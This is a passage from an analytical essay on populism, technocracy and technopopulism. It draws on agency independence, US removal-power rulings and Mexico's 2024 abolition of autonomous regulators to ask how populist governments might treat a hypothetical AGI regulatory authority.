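# Technopopulism and populist governments' use of experts and artificial intelligence

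## What populism, technocracy and an AGI authority are

Populism and technocracy are two accounts of who has the right to govern. Populism is the claim that politics should express the single will of a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. Technocracy is rule justified by expertise, on the view that public problems have correct answers that experts can find. Many populist leaders have governed with economists, engineers and business managers, although commentators usually treat populism and technocracy as opposites. Some have recently turned to artificial intelligence (AI) for work that officials used to do.

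Political scientists have two terms for the combination of populism and technocracy. Christopher Bickerton and Carlo Invernizzi Accetti use "technopopulism" to mean political competition built on joint appeals to the people and to competence. Lenka Buštíková and Petra Guasti use "technocratic populism" to mean a type of populism in which a leader links himself directly to voters through claimed expertise. Technopopulism can therefore describe a whole party system, while technocratic populism describes a particular leader or party.

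The mixture of populism and technocracy would matter if a state set up a public authority to control very advanced AI. The state would have to staff the authority with experts and would probably want to keep politicians at some distance from it, but a populist may eventually win an election and inherit it.

### Two claims to rule

*The Populist Zeitgeist* (Mudde, 2004) defines populism as an ideology that divides society into "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite" and holds that politics should express the general will of the people. The University of Oslo's gloss on this definition explains that the division is moral rather than economic, so a billionaire can belong to the people and a badly paid civil servant to the elite. Mudde also calls populism "thin-centred", meaning that it has few ideas of its own and combines easily with other ideologies, such as socialism or nationalism. In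 everyday speech, "populist" often means simplistic talk or crowd-pleasing policy, such as a tax cut just before an election, but Mudde thought these were better called demagogy and opportunism.

A claim about representation follows from the moral line. Müller (2017) argues in *What Is Populism?* that populists imply they speak for the 100 percent, rather than the 99 percent, and that anyone left over is not properly part of the people. In office they therefore refuse to recognise any opposition as legitimate.

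Mudde's definition of populism does not require a strong leader, though he grants that such leaders are common among populists and help them. Personalism, the concentration of power in one leader whose party exists mainly to serve him, is therefore a separate concept that often accompanies populism but can exist without it.

Technocracy means more than consulting experts, which every government does. Caramani (2017) argues in *Will vs. Reason* that technocrats' power lies in setting political goals as well as the means of reaching them. A minister who asks engineers how thick a dam must be is only consulting them, whereas in a technocracy the engineers would also decide whether the country should have the dam. The justification is that voters lack the time or knowledge to judge and should hand the matter to trustees who can.

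Under these definitions, a populist can accept experts as long as they don't alter the people's wishes. Mudde's example is Social Credit, a successful populist movement in Canada that wanted the people to decide the broad lines of policy and experts to work out how to carry them out. He found that Silvio Berlusconi in Italy and Pim Fortuyn in the Netherlands similarly trusted experts and distrusted politicians.

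### Where to build a power station

Suppose a country needs a large gas-fired power station within ten years and has two possible sites. One is a plain outside the capital, close to demand but upwind of two hundred thousand people. The other is a stretch of coast with few residents, a fishing harbour and no transmission line.

A populist would ask what the people want and expect one answer. He might hold a referendum, or simply announce the answer himself, claiming to know the people. If the answer is the coast, he would consider the matter settled and dismiss a lawsuit from the harbour as the work of a selfish clique or of whoever pays its lawyers.

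A technocrat would give the question to engineers, economists and epidemiologists. They would estimate the price of the new line, the risk of power cuts and the illness that the fumes would cause, combine these into one total for each site, and choose the site with the lower total. A protest would not change the decision unless the protesters had found a mistake in the calculation.

A party politician would start from the fact that suburbs, fishermen, unions and the grid company want different things. Her party has promised construction jobs on the plain, while the rival party's voters live in the suburbs. The parties fight over the plan in an election and then in a parliamentary committee. They may settle on a compromise that no engineer would have designed and nobody campaigned for: a smaller station on the plain, stricter filters, cheaper electricity for the neighbours and a review in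 eight years.

Caramani calls the three ways of reaching a decision plebiscite, expertise and compromise. He treats them as ideal types, and real politicians mix them. Each has problems in the power station example. If the referendum splits 52 to 48, it is hard to find a single will in the result, and the fishermen are part of the people too. The experts' calculation needs a price for a year of human life and for a harbour, and neither can be found by measurement. The bargain between parties is slow, probably costs more than it needs to, and favours groups that can deliver votes.

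### Mediation

The third procedure depends on mediation, which is the work that parties, parliaments, courts, associations and the press do between citizens and those who rule. In the example, the unions, the committee, the parties and the court that hears the harbour's case all mediate.

*Populism and Technocracy*, by Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti, gives the fullest account of what parties contribute. A party carries demands from society to the state, and older writers compared it to a transmission belt. It also changes those demands, because to win it must combine the wishes of many groups into one view of the common good, which then competes with another party's view. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti call this kind of regime "party democracy". In it, parties mediate social conflict, and an outcome is legitimate because fair procedures, namely elections and parliamentary debate, produced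 it, whether or not it matches a prior standard of truth or justice.

Pluralism, which Mudde sets against populism, holds that society consists of many groups and individuals whose views and wishes often differ fundamentally. If that is right, no referendum or calculation will end the disagreement, and the best a country can do is let the groups bargain under rules they all accept. Pluralists value mediation for this reason. The losers then have a reason to obey, since they lost fairly and may win next time. Pluralists also value legitimate opposition, the idea that a citizen may oppose the government without being an enemy of the country or simply mistaken. Populists and technocrats both find it hard to make room for such an opponent, and the theory of technopopulism starts from this similarity.

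### Independent agencies and insulation

Party democracies make some decisions outside party bargaining. Thatcher (2022) records in *Reversing delegation?* that elected governments since the 1980s have handed extensive decision-making powers to central banks, market regulators, courts and international organisations. Academics call these bodies "non-majoritarian institutions". *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation* repeats Mark Thatcher and Alec Stone Sweet's definition, under which such institutions hold specialised public authority of their own and are neither elected by voters nor managed directly by elected officials. An independent agency is a non-majoritarian institution within the executive branch, such as a central bank or an energy regulator.

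Governments limit their own power in this way to make their long-term commitments more credible. A power company that needs thirty years to recover the cost of a plant, for example, wants to know that the next minister will not cut its prices before an election. According to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, independence can signal a commitment to goals that outlast a political cycle.

Insulation is the legal protection of an agency from elected control. AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* describes independence as a bundle of features, including fixed terms, limits on removal and arm's-length procedures for deciding cases, and adds that no American agency has all of them. The typical regulator is also only partly insulated, according to the *RSCAS Regulatory Agencies Report 2009* (2009), which drew a composite from the answers of 175 agencies in 88 countries.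 In this composite, board members serve renewable five-year terms, politicians can dismiss them only on grounds unrelated to their decisions, and the agency chooses its own internal organisation. But politicians can still issue policy instructions, open an inquiry and control the budget.

The rules on dismissal and funding matter most to a regulator's independence. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Institutional Arrangements* points out that a regulator whom the president can dismiss at will has an incentive to serve the president's short-term interests, even if no dismissal ever takes place. Pressure through budgets is less visible. The OECD notes that multi-year funding can protect a regulator from politically motivated cuts, yet most regulators still get their appropriations one year at a time.

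All of this concerns legal independence, meaning what the statute guarantees. Actual independence is how freely the agency decides in practice, and it can be greater or less than its legal independence. A commissioner who cannot be dismissed during a seven-year term may still consult the minister before every ruling, while one with no legal protection may follow her own judgment because dismissing her would cause a scandal.

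On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection. By statute, the president could remove its five commissioners, who serve seven-year terms, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court also overruled the 1935 precedent on which that limit rested, reasoning that officers who exercise executive power must answer to the president, and through him to the voters. On the same day, the Court sided with a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, whom the president had tried to dismiss. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court upheld the legal protection of the bank's governors because of the bank's distinct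 history. Ballotpedia reports that the vote in the Federal Reserve case was 5–4 and that the Court left open whether the president may still remove the governor for cause.

The Congressional Research Service expects that the president will be able to remove members of dozens of other commissions at will. Congress would still have weaker tools, such as requiring Senate consent for more appointments, a quorum before a commission acts, or a supermajority vote so that a member from the minority party must agree. These requirements would slow an agency down and might stop it from acting at all.

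### What an AGI authority would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. An AGI authority is a hypothetical public body with legal power over the development or use of such systems. People who propose one tend to take as models the regulators of nuclear power, medicines and aviation, and the powers they have in mind are mostly of five kinds:

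- Licensing. A developer would need permission before it trained or released a system above some threshold of capability or size, and the authority could refuse, attach conditions or withdraw the licence.
- Inspection. Officials could enter offices and data centres, read records and question staff.
- Access to models. The authority's own scientists could test a system before release, including versions that the developer uses only internally or that lack the safeguards of the public product.
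- Control of computing power. Training an advanced system takes large numbers of specialised chips in buildings that are hard to hide, so the authority could register the chips, require notice of large training runs and order a run to stop.
- Incident reports. Developers would have to disclose dangerous behaviour, thefts and near misses within a set time, much as airlines do.

Proposals differ over whether the body should be national or international, and over how far it should stand from elected politicians.

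No such authority exists. No public body combines powers this broad with the insulation of an independent central bank. The European Union's AI Office has legal powers over the makers of general-purpose models, but it is part of the European Commission. The British AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, tests advanced models but depends on the firms' cooperation. Any forecast of what a populist government would do to an AGI authority therefore relies on comparisons with older agencies and on what has happened to weaker AI bodies.

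The analogy between an AGI authority and a central bank is imperfect in at least two ways, though it is the most tempting one because central banks have a long record. A central bank usually has a target that outsiders can check every month, and investors who may sell the currency if a president interferes. An AGI authority would have neither, at least at first. It would also have a say over who may build the most capable machines, a power that a leader might want for himself.

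The U.S. Supreme Court treats writing rules for private parties and deciding cases against them as executive power. A federal body that licensed AI companies would do both, so after *Slaughter* the president could very likely fire its heads at will, whatever the statute said.

### Four fates of an agency

Abolition ends an agency's legal existence, whether its functions disappear or pass to a ministry. The visible signs are a repealed statute and a closing date, which a minister usually announces. Elected officials can also take back a single power and leave the agency its other powers. Scholars call attempts to reverse delegation "de-delegation". HKU Law's *Alec Stone Sweet et al on Reversing Delegation?* (2023) contains the abstract of a journal issue on the subject.

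Hollowing out leaves an agency's name and statute in place but takes away the staff, money or access it needs to act. The signs are empty posts, fewer inspections, and reports that come late or never, which can be hard to distinguish from ordinary cost-cutting. A quorum rule is one of the protections Congress can still use, but it makes hollowing out easier, because a president who nominates nobody can leave a commission unable to decide anything.

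Under political capture, an agency keeps its powers but uses them to serve the leader or the ruling party instead of its legal mandate. The agency would look busy and well funded, but its decisions about licences and investigations would begin to depend on who supports the government. Elections are meant to allow changes in policy, so a new government that tightens or loosens AI rules within the statute has not captured the agency.

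Industry capture is the same diversion, but in favour of the firms that the agency should oversee. Outsiders would notice rules that resemble the largest companies' drafts, few refusals, and officials who come from those companies and return to them. If a leader has allies among the firms, the two kinds of capture may be impossible to distinguish.

### The question

In *Democratic Backsliding and Public Administration*, Bauer, Peters and colleagues write that a new government can sideline, ignore or use the bureaucracy it inherits. For an AGI authority, the question is whether a populist government would abolish it or keep it and make it serve the leader.

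One view is that populists and technocrats can work together because both oppose parties and other mediating bodies. Another is that populists will abolish expert bodies because they see them as strongholds of the elite. A third is that populists will take over these bodies and use their powers. A fourth is that elected leaders should direct expert bodies, because voters chose the leaders but not the experts.

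## The view that populists and technocrats share an opponent

Populists and technocrats often describe each other as enemies. Marine Le Pen, the French nationalist leader, has campaigned against the "European technocracy". Mario Monti, an economist and former prime minister of Italy, has blamed the crisis of European institutions on the short-term thinking of populists. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti accept that this quarrel is real, but they think both camps agree in rejecting party democracy.

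If this view is right, populist leaders can work with experts without betraying their principles. It is less clear that they could work with an independent agency, because the theory is mainly about parties.

### Two arguments against parties

The argument starts from the two features of party democracy: mediation by parties and legitimacy through fair procedures. Both require parties to accept that they are only parts of a whole. A farmers' party may believe that what helps farmers helps the country, but it knows that the workers' party believes the same about workers and that nobody can prove either party right.

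Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti examine one theorist who defends populism and one who defends independent expert bodies. The first is the philosopher Ernesto Laclau, whose ideas several populist movements have adopted. In *On Populist Reason* (2005), Laclau explains how such a movement forms. Many groups have demands that the state has not met, such as lower rents for tenants, a clinic for a village or higher pay for teachers. These demands have little in common until someone blames a single enemy, usually an elite, for the failure to meet them. One demand then comes to stand for the rest, and its supporters claim to be the people as a whole. Laclau calls this last step "hegemony".

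Laclau contrasts populism with a society that handles every demand separately, through a welfare office or a market. Tenants might get lower rents in such a society, but he thinks it would have only administration and no politics. He values populism because it preserves political conflict.

Laclau rejects mediation outright, associating it with Hegel's philosophy, in which reason reconciles every conflict in a higher unity. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti reply that mediation requires only that parties revise their supporters' demands to fit one programme. In Laclau's account, the demands stay unchanged and only a common enemy, the elite, holds them together, so a populist movement that got rid of the elite would break up.

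Fair procedures also have little place in Laclau's theory. Once one part of society stands for the whole, its opponents look like enemies of the people, and there is no point in bargaining with them. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti note that Laclau almost never mentions majority rule or individual rights. He writes far more about the emotional attachment that lets a part stand for the whole.

Their second theorist, Pierre Rosanvallon, worries about the same gap between part and whole. He argues in *Democratic Legitimacy* (2011) that an election produces a majority, which is only part of the people, and that democracies have relied on the fiction that the majority is everyone. He wants other institutions to represent what this fiction leaves out. Career civil servants would do so by identifying with the general interest, and central banks and expert commissions by being impartial. These bodies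 would share sovereign power with parliament instead of taking orders from it.

Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti find both features of party democracy missing from Rosanvallon's work as well. Rosanvallon treats parties as vehicles for special interests, hardly different from lobbies, and overlooks their role as mediators. He also treats majority voting as a practical substitute for unanimity, which implies that a general will exists before anyone votes. If a right answer exists before the vote, some people will be better than others at finding it, and it becomes hard to explain why they should not rule.

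So a defender and a critic of populism want to replace the same thing. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti conclude that populism and technocracy are "two sides of the same coin". A country cannot return to party democracy by mixing the two, because party democracy is not a midpoint between them. They also note that Rosanvallon defends expert bodies in the name of the people against their political leaders, a defence that a populist could also use.

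This argument rests on a close reading of two books, which Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti chose as clear illustrations, not as a sample. Rosanvallon is a debatable choice, since he proposes his independent bodies as a supplement to elections and has written against populism. The reading shows that a thinker can reach the same objection to parties from a populist or a technocratic starting point, but it is not evidence of what populists do in office.

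### What the two forms share and where they part

Caramani compares populism and technocracy more systematically, as two theories of representation. He finds that both assume society has a single general interest, which exists before politics and which someone can discover, and that competing groups and programmes are therefore unnecessary. Both also assume that whoever knows the general interest should act on it directly, without parties or other bodies in between, and that no one else can hold that person to account.

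Caramani distinguishes rulers' accountability to voters from their accountability to courts, treaties and other checks. In populist theory, the leader and the people are supposed to be one, so voters who punished the leader would be punishing themselves, while in technocratic theory voters don't know enough to judge their rulers. Neither theory gives a reason to let a court or a treaty obstruct the interest of the whole society.

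Populists believe that the people's will reveals that interest, while technocrats believe that reason does. Populists therefore promise responsiveness, meaning that government will do what people want. Technocrats promise responsibility, meaning that government will do what is good for people in the long run. Populists complain that parties have stopped listening to voters, while technocrats complain that parties follow opinion polls too closely. Populists also ask people to trust them because they are like ordinary people, whereas experts ask for trust because they are different.

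| | Populism | Technocracy | Party government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common good | Exists before politics | Exists before politics | Parties offer rival versions |
| Link between citizens and rulers | Direct | Direct | Through parties |
| Accountability | None | None | To voters and to other institutions |
| Source of legitimacy | Will of the people | Reason | Competition |
| Main promise | Responsiveness | Responsibility | Accountability |
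| Role of voters | Give rulers a "disguised mandate" | Entrust decisions to experts | Choose a programme |
| View of opponents | Corrupt | Irrational | Legitimate |

The "disguised mandate" in the table is Caramani's term for a gap between what populists claim and what they do. A populist says he only carries out the people's instructions, but he also interprets what they want, and questioning him means questioning the people. In practice he has as much discretion as an expert would. This makes it easier for one politician to claim both that he knows what the people want and that he knows how to get it.

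### From ideas to elections

In *Technopopulism* (2021), Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti shifted their attention from theorists to politicians competing for votes. The book's main claim, as Olzi summarises it in *La democrazia in pericolo* (2024), is that populism and technocracy have become the main poles of contemporary democratic politics. The same party can draw on both, so they do not divide parties into two camps as left and right did. In this account, populists claim to embody the people, and technocrats claim the skill to turn the people's will into policy. Caramani's technocrats, by contrast, replace the people's will with their own judgment.

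Bickerton set out the book's historical explanation for the change in *The New Logic of Democratic Politics*, a 2021 interview with Laczó. For much of the twentieth century, mass parties organised daily life. A Dutch Catholic or a French communist might have chosen a newspaper, a football club and friends from within one community, and the party spoke for that community in parliament. These communities began to break up in the 1960s. Politicians who no longer came from any particular group started to appeal to everyone. Promising what the people want suits that purpose, and so does promising competent government, which seems to favour nobody.

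Persuasion's *The Logic of Technopopulism* lists the three main cases in the book, which combine the appeals in different ways:

- **Through a party.** Tony Blair's New Labour, in Britain, played down the party's roots in the labour movement. Blair called Labour the political wing of the British people.
- **Through a leader.** Emmanuel Macron attacked the French political class and gave his movement, En Marche, his own initials. He also presented himself as the best-trained problem-solver in the country. During the pandemic, his entourage claimed that he had learned enough to go beyond the scientists and decide for himself.
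- **Through ordinary members.** Italy's Five Star Movement, which the comedian Beppe Grillo and the internet entrepreneur Gianroberto Casaleggio founded, declared in its own rules that it was not a party. Casaleggio believed that the web could pool what nurses, engineers and teachers know and so solve large public problems.

Five Star's idea of expertise was very different from Macron's. According to Democracy Paradox's *Chris Bickerton Defines Technopopulism* (2021), Grillo once said that a housewife would make a better finance minister than a politician because she knows how to balance a budget. The movement also had an anti-vaccine streak, but Bickerton thinks Grillo objected to establishment knowledge and not to knowledge as such, since he had made his name on stage by gathering facts about financial and political scandals.

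Italy also shows that the combination of populism and technocracy is unstable. *Varieties of Technocratic Populism around the World* (Guasti and Buštíková, 2020) summarises a study by Antonino Castaldo and Luca Verzichelli, who compared several Italian leaders. Silvio Berlusconi ran as a successful businessman taking on the system. Monti, who was popular as a technocrat and avoided populism, could not turn his popularity into votes. Matteo Salvini, a later populist, replaced the appeal to competence with nativism.

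### The state as a firm

Andrej Babiš, a very rich Czech businessman who led the party ANO and governed during the pandemic, made the claim to competence in its simplest form when he promised to run the country like a firm. According to the political scientists Seán Hanley and Milada Anna Vachudova, quoted in Democracy Paradox, ANO called itself a movement of non-politicians who championed the people against corrupt and inefficient parties.

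Comparing the state to a firm implies a government with no official opposition to argue for different policies. The owner of a firm sets its goals, hires specialists to meet them and dismisses those who fail or disagree. Customers may complain about the service, but they have no say in the plan. Guasti and Buštíková describe technocratic populism similarly, writing that the claim to run the state as a firm lets leaders dismiss their opponents as amateurs who enjoy endless parliamentary debate. Voters are supposed to give up politics and watch experts solve their problems.

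The experts have little independence under this arrangement. Guasti and Buštíková conclude that they "serve at the pleasure of the populist leader". The leader replaces unpopular experts and uses popular ones to increase his own appeal. This favors policies that please voters immediately over those whose benefits take years to appear. Part of the evidence comes from Buštíková and Pavol Baboš's study of the Czech and Slovak governments during the first wave of Covid-19. Both governments bypassed established crisis-management bodies, followed public opinion closely and politicized expertise.

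This is good evidence of what such leaders want from experts, but weaker evidence of what they could do to an insulated agency, because a prime minister can replace his epidemiologists more easily than he can remove a regulator with a fixed term. A pandemic also gives a leader unusual reasons to watch public opinion from week to week.

Scholars disagree about how dangerous the arrangement is. Bickerton told Laczó that technopopulism works within electoral competition and does not try to end it. But it does make politics more bitter, because a politician who believes his policy is simply correct has difficulty accepting that a decent person could oppose it. Guasti, who studied the Czech Republic from 2013 to 2020, is more worried. She found that technocratic populists in power tend to strengthen the executive and weaken courts, parliament and the press unless other institutions and civil society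 restrain them. The two differ partly because Bickerton is describing how politicians compete for votes, while Guasti is describing what one politician did after winning.

### Why independence makes an agency a rival

In technopopulism, politicians claim competence for themselves and bring experts into politics to support the claim. Bickerton wrote in the New Statesman in 2020 that technopopulism does not move decisions from politicians to independent bodies, although governments still do that for other reasons. The term is easy to misread, however, and the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck later wrote in *In the Superstate*, in the London Review of Books, that technopopulism "advises us to turn governance over to independent experts".

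Streeck's mistake is understandable, because the meaning of "technocracy" changed between the article and the book. The article began with the growing power of unelected regulators, and Rosanvallon, its example of a technocratic thinker, defends such bodies. The book uses the term for politicians who ask for votes on the basis of their competence, not for independent agencies.

Bickerton's example is the pandemic. Scientists stood beside prime ministers at press conferences and commented on the figures, but most governments did not give them the power to decide. Donald Trump promoted his own experts and interpretations of the data rather than rejecting all expert opinion, so the American debate became a contest between "my expert" and "yours".

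An AGI authority would be a more serious matter for such a leader because it would have legal powers as well as opinions. Suppose a president has promised voters that a national company will release the world's most capable AI system by the summer. The authority's scientists test the system, find that its safeguards fail and refuse a licence. The president has claimed to know both what the country wants and how to provide it, and the scientists have now contradicted him on both points. The head of the authority also says she acts for the whole country, not a faction. Rosanvallon values independent bodies for this reason, but a populist believes that only he can speak for the whole country. That makes her his rival, and he cannot defeat her at an election if her term is secure.

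If the leader can dismiss the head of the authority, its laboratory and powers become useful to him. Her approval would assure voters that experts had checked the system, and she could refuse approval to companies he distrusts. If a release went badly, he could blame her and appoint someone else. Guasti and Buštíková found that technocratic populists hide behind experts to avoid accountability. He would lose these advantages if he abolished the authority. A leader who thinks this way would therefore attack the authority's insulation from political control first, and might never want to close it.

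He would have to be careful, though. Bickerton argues that experts have authority because people think they stand outside politics, and that they lose it when politicians use them too openly. A head who approved everything the president wanted would soon convince nobody. The president would gain most from an authority that remained independent only in law, at least as long as voters didn't notice.

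### Does the concept cover too much?

A concept that includes Blair, Macron, Five Star and Babiš may be too broad to explain anything. It also covers Boris Johnson and, as partial cases, the radical left of Podemos in Spain and the radical right of the Lega in Italy. Bungacast's *The Age of Technopopulism* (2021) points out that, according to the theory, political conflict today is between different types of technopopulists, not between technopopulists and, say, socialists or conservatives. This makes it hard to say who could count as evidence against the theory.

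Bickerton replies that technopopulism is a "logic" of the whole political field, a set of incentives that everyone who wants to win has to reckon with, rather than something that belongs to particular politicians. According to a College of Europe description of the book, this logic lies on top of the older contest between left and right and has not replaced it. On this view, the difference between Macron and Grillo is the kind of knowledge each claims. The Czech case also fits. Bickerton said he was not at all surprised that the Pirate Party, which combined an anti-political appeal with faith in technology, came to lead the opposition to Babiš when Babiš ran into trouble.

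The reply is coherent, and the theory explains some otherwise puzzling things, such as why some populists attack experts and boast of their own competence in the same speech. It also offers a reason why politics can become more bitter while the parties' policies grow more alike. But some of its explanations look too easy. Bickerton says that Le Pen lost the 2017 presidential election partly because she was "not technopopulist enough", having shown in a televised debate that she did not understand her own policy on the euro. He also mentions that many French voters still considered it taboo to vote for her. Nobody can tell from a single election how much each cause mattered.

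Streeck raises a different objection, using Angela Merkel as a test case. The former German chancellor presented herself as a scientist trained to solve problems by working backwards from the desired result. In 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear accident, she decided to close nuclear power stations that she had earlier, as a physicist, declared safe. Streeck argues that she did so because of opinion polls and the hope of a coalition with the Greens, and that physics had little to do with it. If he is right, a leader's talk of competence can hide ordinary party calculation. To predict how such a leader would treat an AGI authority, one would also need to know which voters, allies and companies the leader had to please.

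Streeck also complains that Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti focus too much on parties and too little on other mediators, above all trade unions. They hope that more democratic parties can reconnect citizens with the state, but Streeck thinks no party system could do this alone, because employers and workers have conflicts that they must settle by bargaining.

### From parties to agencies

Even if populists and technocrats are both hostile to parties, populists need not be hostile to agencies. Rosanvallon distrusts parties and wants independent agencies for that reason. A populist who distrusts parties may see agencies as part of the elite, or as a useful weapon against the parties. Caramani's comparison gives some reason to expect hostility, since populists see no need for checks such as an agency that can refuse a president. But this is a reason to resent the agency's power to refuse, which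 the president could remove while keeping the agency.

The European evidence is mixed, as one would expect if hostility to parties did not determine how populists treat technocrats. Marion Reiser and Jörg Hebenstreit compared populist parties' attitudes to the European Union, perhaps the most technocratic organisation that European voters encounter. According to Guasti and Buštíková, they found that Babiš's ANO and the Bulgarian party GERB did not criticise the EU's technocracy, while Five Star and the Slovak party OĽaNO did, although all four parties appealed to competence at home. Blair's government gave independent experts at the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997, within days of taking office. In Latin America, too, populists and technocrats have coexisted more often than they have clashed.

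These cases suggest that the kind of expertise a leader claims may matter more than his hostility to parties. A leader like Babiš or Macron, who presents himself as the most competent man in the country, needs specialists around him and can use an expert agency. Grillo's version of populism, in which a housewife could run the finance ministry, gives specialists a much smaller role. A government that held this view would have little reason to keep an expert authority, even an obedient one.

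## The view that populists abolish expert bodies

The argument that a populist government would close an AGI authority draws on the work of several political scientists. An independent agency reminds voters that unelected officials can overrule elected ones. It also constrains the leader, who may gain public approval by closing it. If closing it proves to be a mistake, the country will need many years to rebuild the lost expertise.

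Suppose an AGI authority has stopped two large training runs in a year. The president complains that the country is losing jobs and its lead over foreign rivals because of unelected officials. The authority's scientists reply that they saw something dangerous in their tests, but that publishing the details would teach others how to reproduce it. Voters can't check the evidence and have to trust one side, and only the president has a campaign organisation to persuade them.

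### Agencies without defenders

A "regulatory state" governs markets through rules and independent agencies rather than through direct control. *The Global Retreat of the Regulatory State* (Yesilkagit, Papadopoulos and Coban, 2025) argues that this model spread around the world without winning much support outside elite policy circles. Its defenders justified it by expertise and by the stability it gave investors, which mean little to most voters. Courts and central banks have built reputations over time, but many other agencies have no visible supporters who would fight for their independence. Populists can therefore describe them as servants of the elite at little political risk.

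An AGI authority would probably have an extreme form of this weakness, because its successes would be accidents that never happened. The companies it regulated might not defend it either. Yesilkagit and colleagues expect firms to split over populist attacks on regulators, because some want stable rules and others profit from weaker ones. They mention that Brazilian agribusiness allied itself with President Jair Bolsonaro, whose government loosened environmental rules in the Amazon.

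The worldwide retreat is less well established than the paper's title suggests. The paper mainly proposes future research, and most of its examples, including Hungary, Poland and Turkey, are of governments that took control of regulators without closing them. This is better evidence that agencies are losing their independence than that they are disappearing.

### Why voters might approve

*Drain the Swamp* (Gratton and Lee, 2025) offers a mathematical model in which voters rationally support a government that throws out experienced officials, even though they lose expertise as a result. An experienced official can detect threats that voters cannot see, and can order burdensome emergency measures against them. She and the voters would agree on what to do if everyone knew whether the threat was real. But a false alarm harms her less than it harms them, for instance because her job is more secure,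 so she may be tempted to act without having detected anything. The voters' only remedy is to replace her with a novice, who will need time to become as good at detecting threats.

Very competent officials have little reason to raise false alarms in this model, because they would almost certainly have noticed a real threat. False alarms are more likely to come from officials who are less sure of what they see. If the press and parliament can discover what an official knew, voters may wait for proof before they dismiss her. But voters may also dismiss an official without proof, and sometimes she was telling the truth. An AGI authority that stopped a training run because of secret test results would be in the same position.

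Gratton and Lee also find that legal protection from dismissal can make matters worse in a democracy that works well, because voters lose their means of disciplining officials and may demand something more drastic. Where populist purges already happen, protection can make them rarer, although officials and voters remain in conflict. Legal protection might therefore shield the head of an AGI authority from the president while making voters more eager to abolish the authority itself.

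The model is about replacing officials, so applying it to agency closures is an extrapolation. Gratton and Lee's European survey evidence shows only a correlation between distrust of public servants and support for anti-elite populist parties, and does not measure whether voters want any particular agency closed.

### Mexico's reform of 2024

Mexico is the clearest case of a populist movement closing expert bodies by law. Andrés Manuel López Obrador, president from 2018 to 2024, had long attacked what he called a "golden bureaucracy". According to Dussauge-Laguna's *How populists damage governments*, he used this phrase and the language of austerity to justify cutting budgets and taking more personal control over the administration. On 5 February 2024 he proposed a constitutional amendment to abolish seven bodies.

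The amendment passed under his successor and ally, Claudia Sheinbaum. The lower house approved it on 20 November by 347 votes to 128, according to a committee report, the Senado de la República's *Dictamen de las Comisiones Unidas de Puntos Constitucionales, y de Estudios Legislativos* (2024). The Senate followed on 28 November by 86 to 42, according to Reuters' *Mexican senate passes proposal to abolish autonomous bodies* (2024). The lower house, the Cámara de Diputados (2024), then announced that 21 local legislatures, including Mexico City's, had ratified the change. Sheinbaum's government published it on 20 December.

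López Obrador's main stated reason was cost. He argued in his proposal that the bodies duplicated the work of ministries and that there could be no rich government with a poor people. He calculated that their budgets from 2018 to 2024 would have covered about 5.4 million old-age pension payments. The lower house added a more plainly populist argument, that the bodies had favoured the economic and political interests of privileged groups. The published amendment, the Diario Oficial de la Federación's *Decreto por el que se reforman, adicionan y derogan diversas disposiciones* (2024), sends any savings to a pension fund.

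The savings are hard to judge. The proposal puts the bodies' funding since their creation at 32.3 billion pesos, but its pension comparison uses the same figure for the years since 2018 alone. The state must also continue most of the bodies' work, and the decree transfers staff along with functions.

| Body | Its work | Where its functions went |
|---|---|---|
| INAI | Access to public information, data protection | Mainly the Anti-Corruption and Good Government ministry |
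| Cofece | Competition | A new antitrust commission attached to the economy ministry |
| IFT | Telecommunications and broadcasting | The executive, with a new commission, the CRT |
| CRE | Energy | The energy ministry |
| CNH | Oil and gas | The energy ministry |
| Coneval | Measuring poverty, evaluating social programmes | INEGI, the national statistics institute |
| Mejoredu | Improving education | The education ministry |

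The seven bodies differed in legal status. The two energy regulators already belonged to the executive branch, for example, while the constitution had made INAI, Cofece and the IFT autonomous. The reform also left some expert bodies intact. López Obrador's proposal cited a development plan that promised to respect the central bank's autonomous decisions, which fits the idea that central banks are harder to attack than other agencies.

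### Abolished or taken over?

One objection to the prediction that populists will close expert agencies is that a leader who abolishes an agency gives up powers he might want. Mexico's government gave up very little. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Mexico Congress takes first step to scrap some regulatory bodies* (2024), Sheinbaum argued that the agencies' functions would not disappear because ministries would take them over. For example, the executive now grants and revokes broadcasting concessions itself.

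All seven bodies were legally abolished, but what followed varied. Coneval's work went to a statistics institute that has constitutional autonomy. The new antitrust commission has "technical and operational independence" under the decree, and must keep its investigators separate from those who decide cases. Mondaq's *Outlook 2026*, a law firm's forecast, suggests that the commission's closeness to the government could even help it act against monopolies. But according to El Economista's *Gobierno propone reducir a la mitad el presupuesto antimonopolios* (2026), the government's proposed budget for 2027 would give the commission 48 percent less than Cofece spent in its last full year, although the commission has more duties.

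The telecommunications regulator lost more of its independence. The OECD found that Mexico reversed its 2013 move to create an independent regulator when it replaced that body with the CRT, according to El CEO's *Desaparición del órgano autónomo de telecomunicaciones, el giro regulatorio más importante* (2026).

The transfer of INAI's functions looks most like a takeover, because a ministry now hears citizens' appeals when the government refuses them information. *El péndulo sigue su marcha*, an opinion column in Pulso, cites a count by the free-expression group Article 19, which found that INAI's successor threw out 99.6 percent of the 2,253 appeals it received in its first months. This is alarming, but the column does not give INAI's own rate for comparison, and some of the appeals may have had procedural faults.

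Mexico City's congress replaced the board of the city's transparency institute with a single head inside the executive. Excélsior's *Congreso de CDMX extingue al INFO; aprueban nuevo instituto de transparencia* reports that a deputy from the ruling party, Morena, insisted the institute had not disappeared but had been transformed, while a politician from the opposition PRI said it had been subordinated to the executive. Both descriptions are partly right. A president could likewise close an AGI authority and give its licensing powers to a technology minister. The country would still have AI licences, but the minister could grant or refuse them on the president's orders.

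### How hard it is to close an agency

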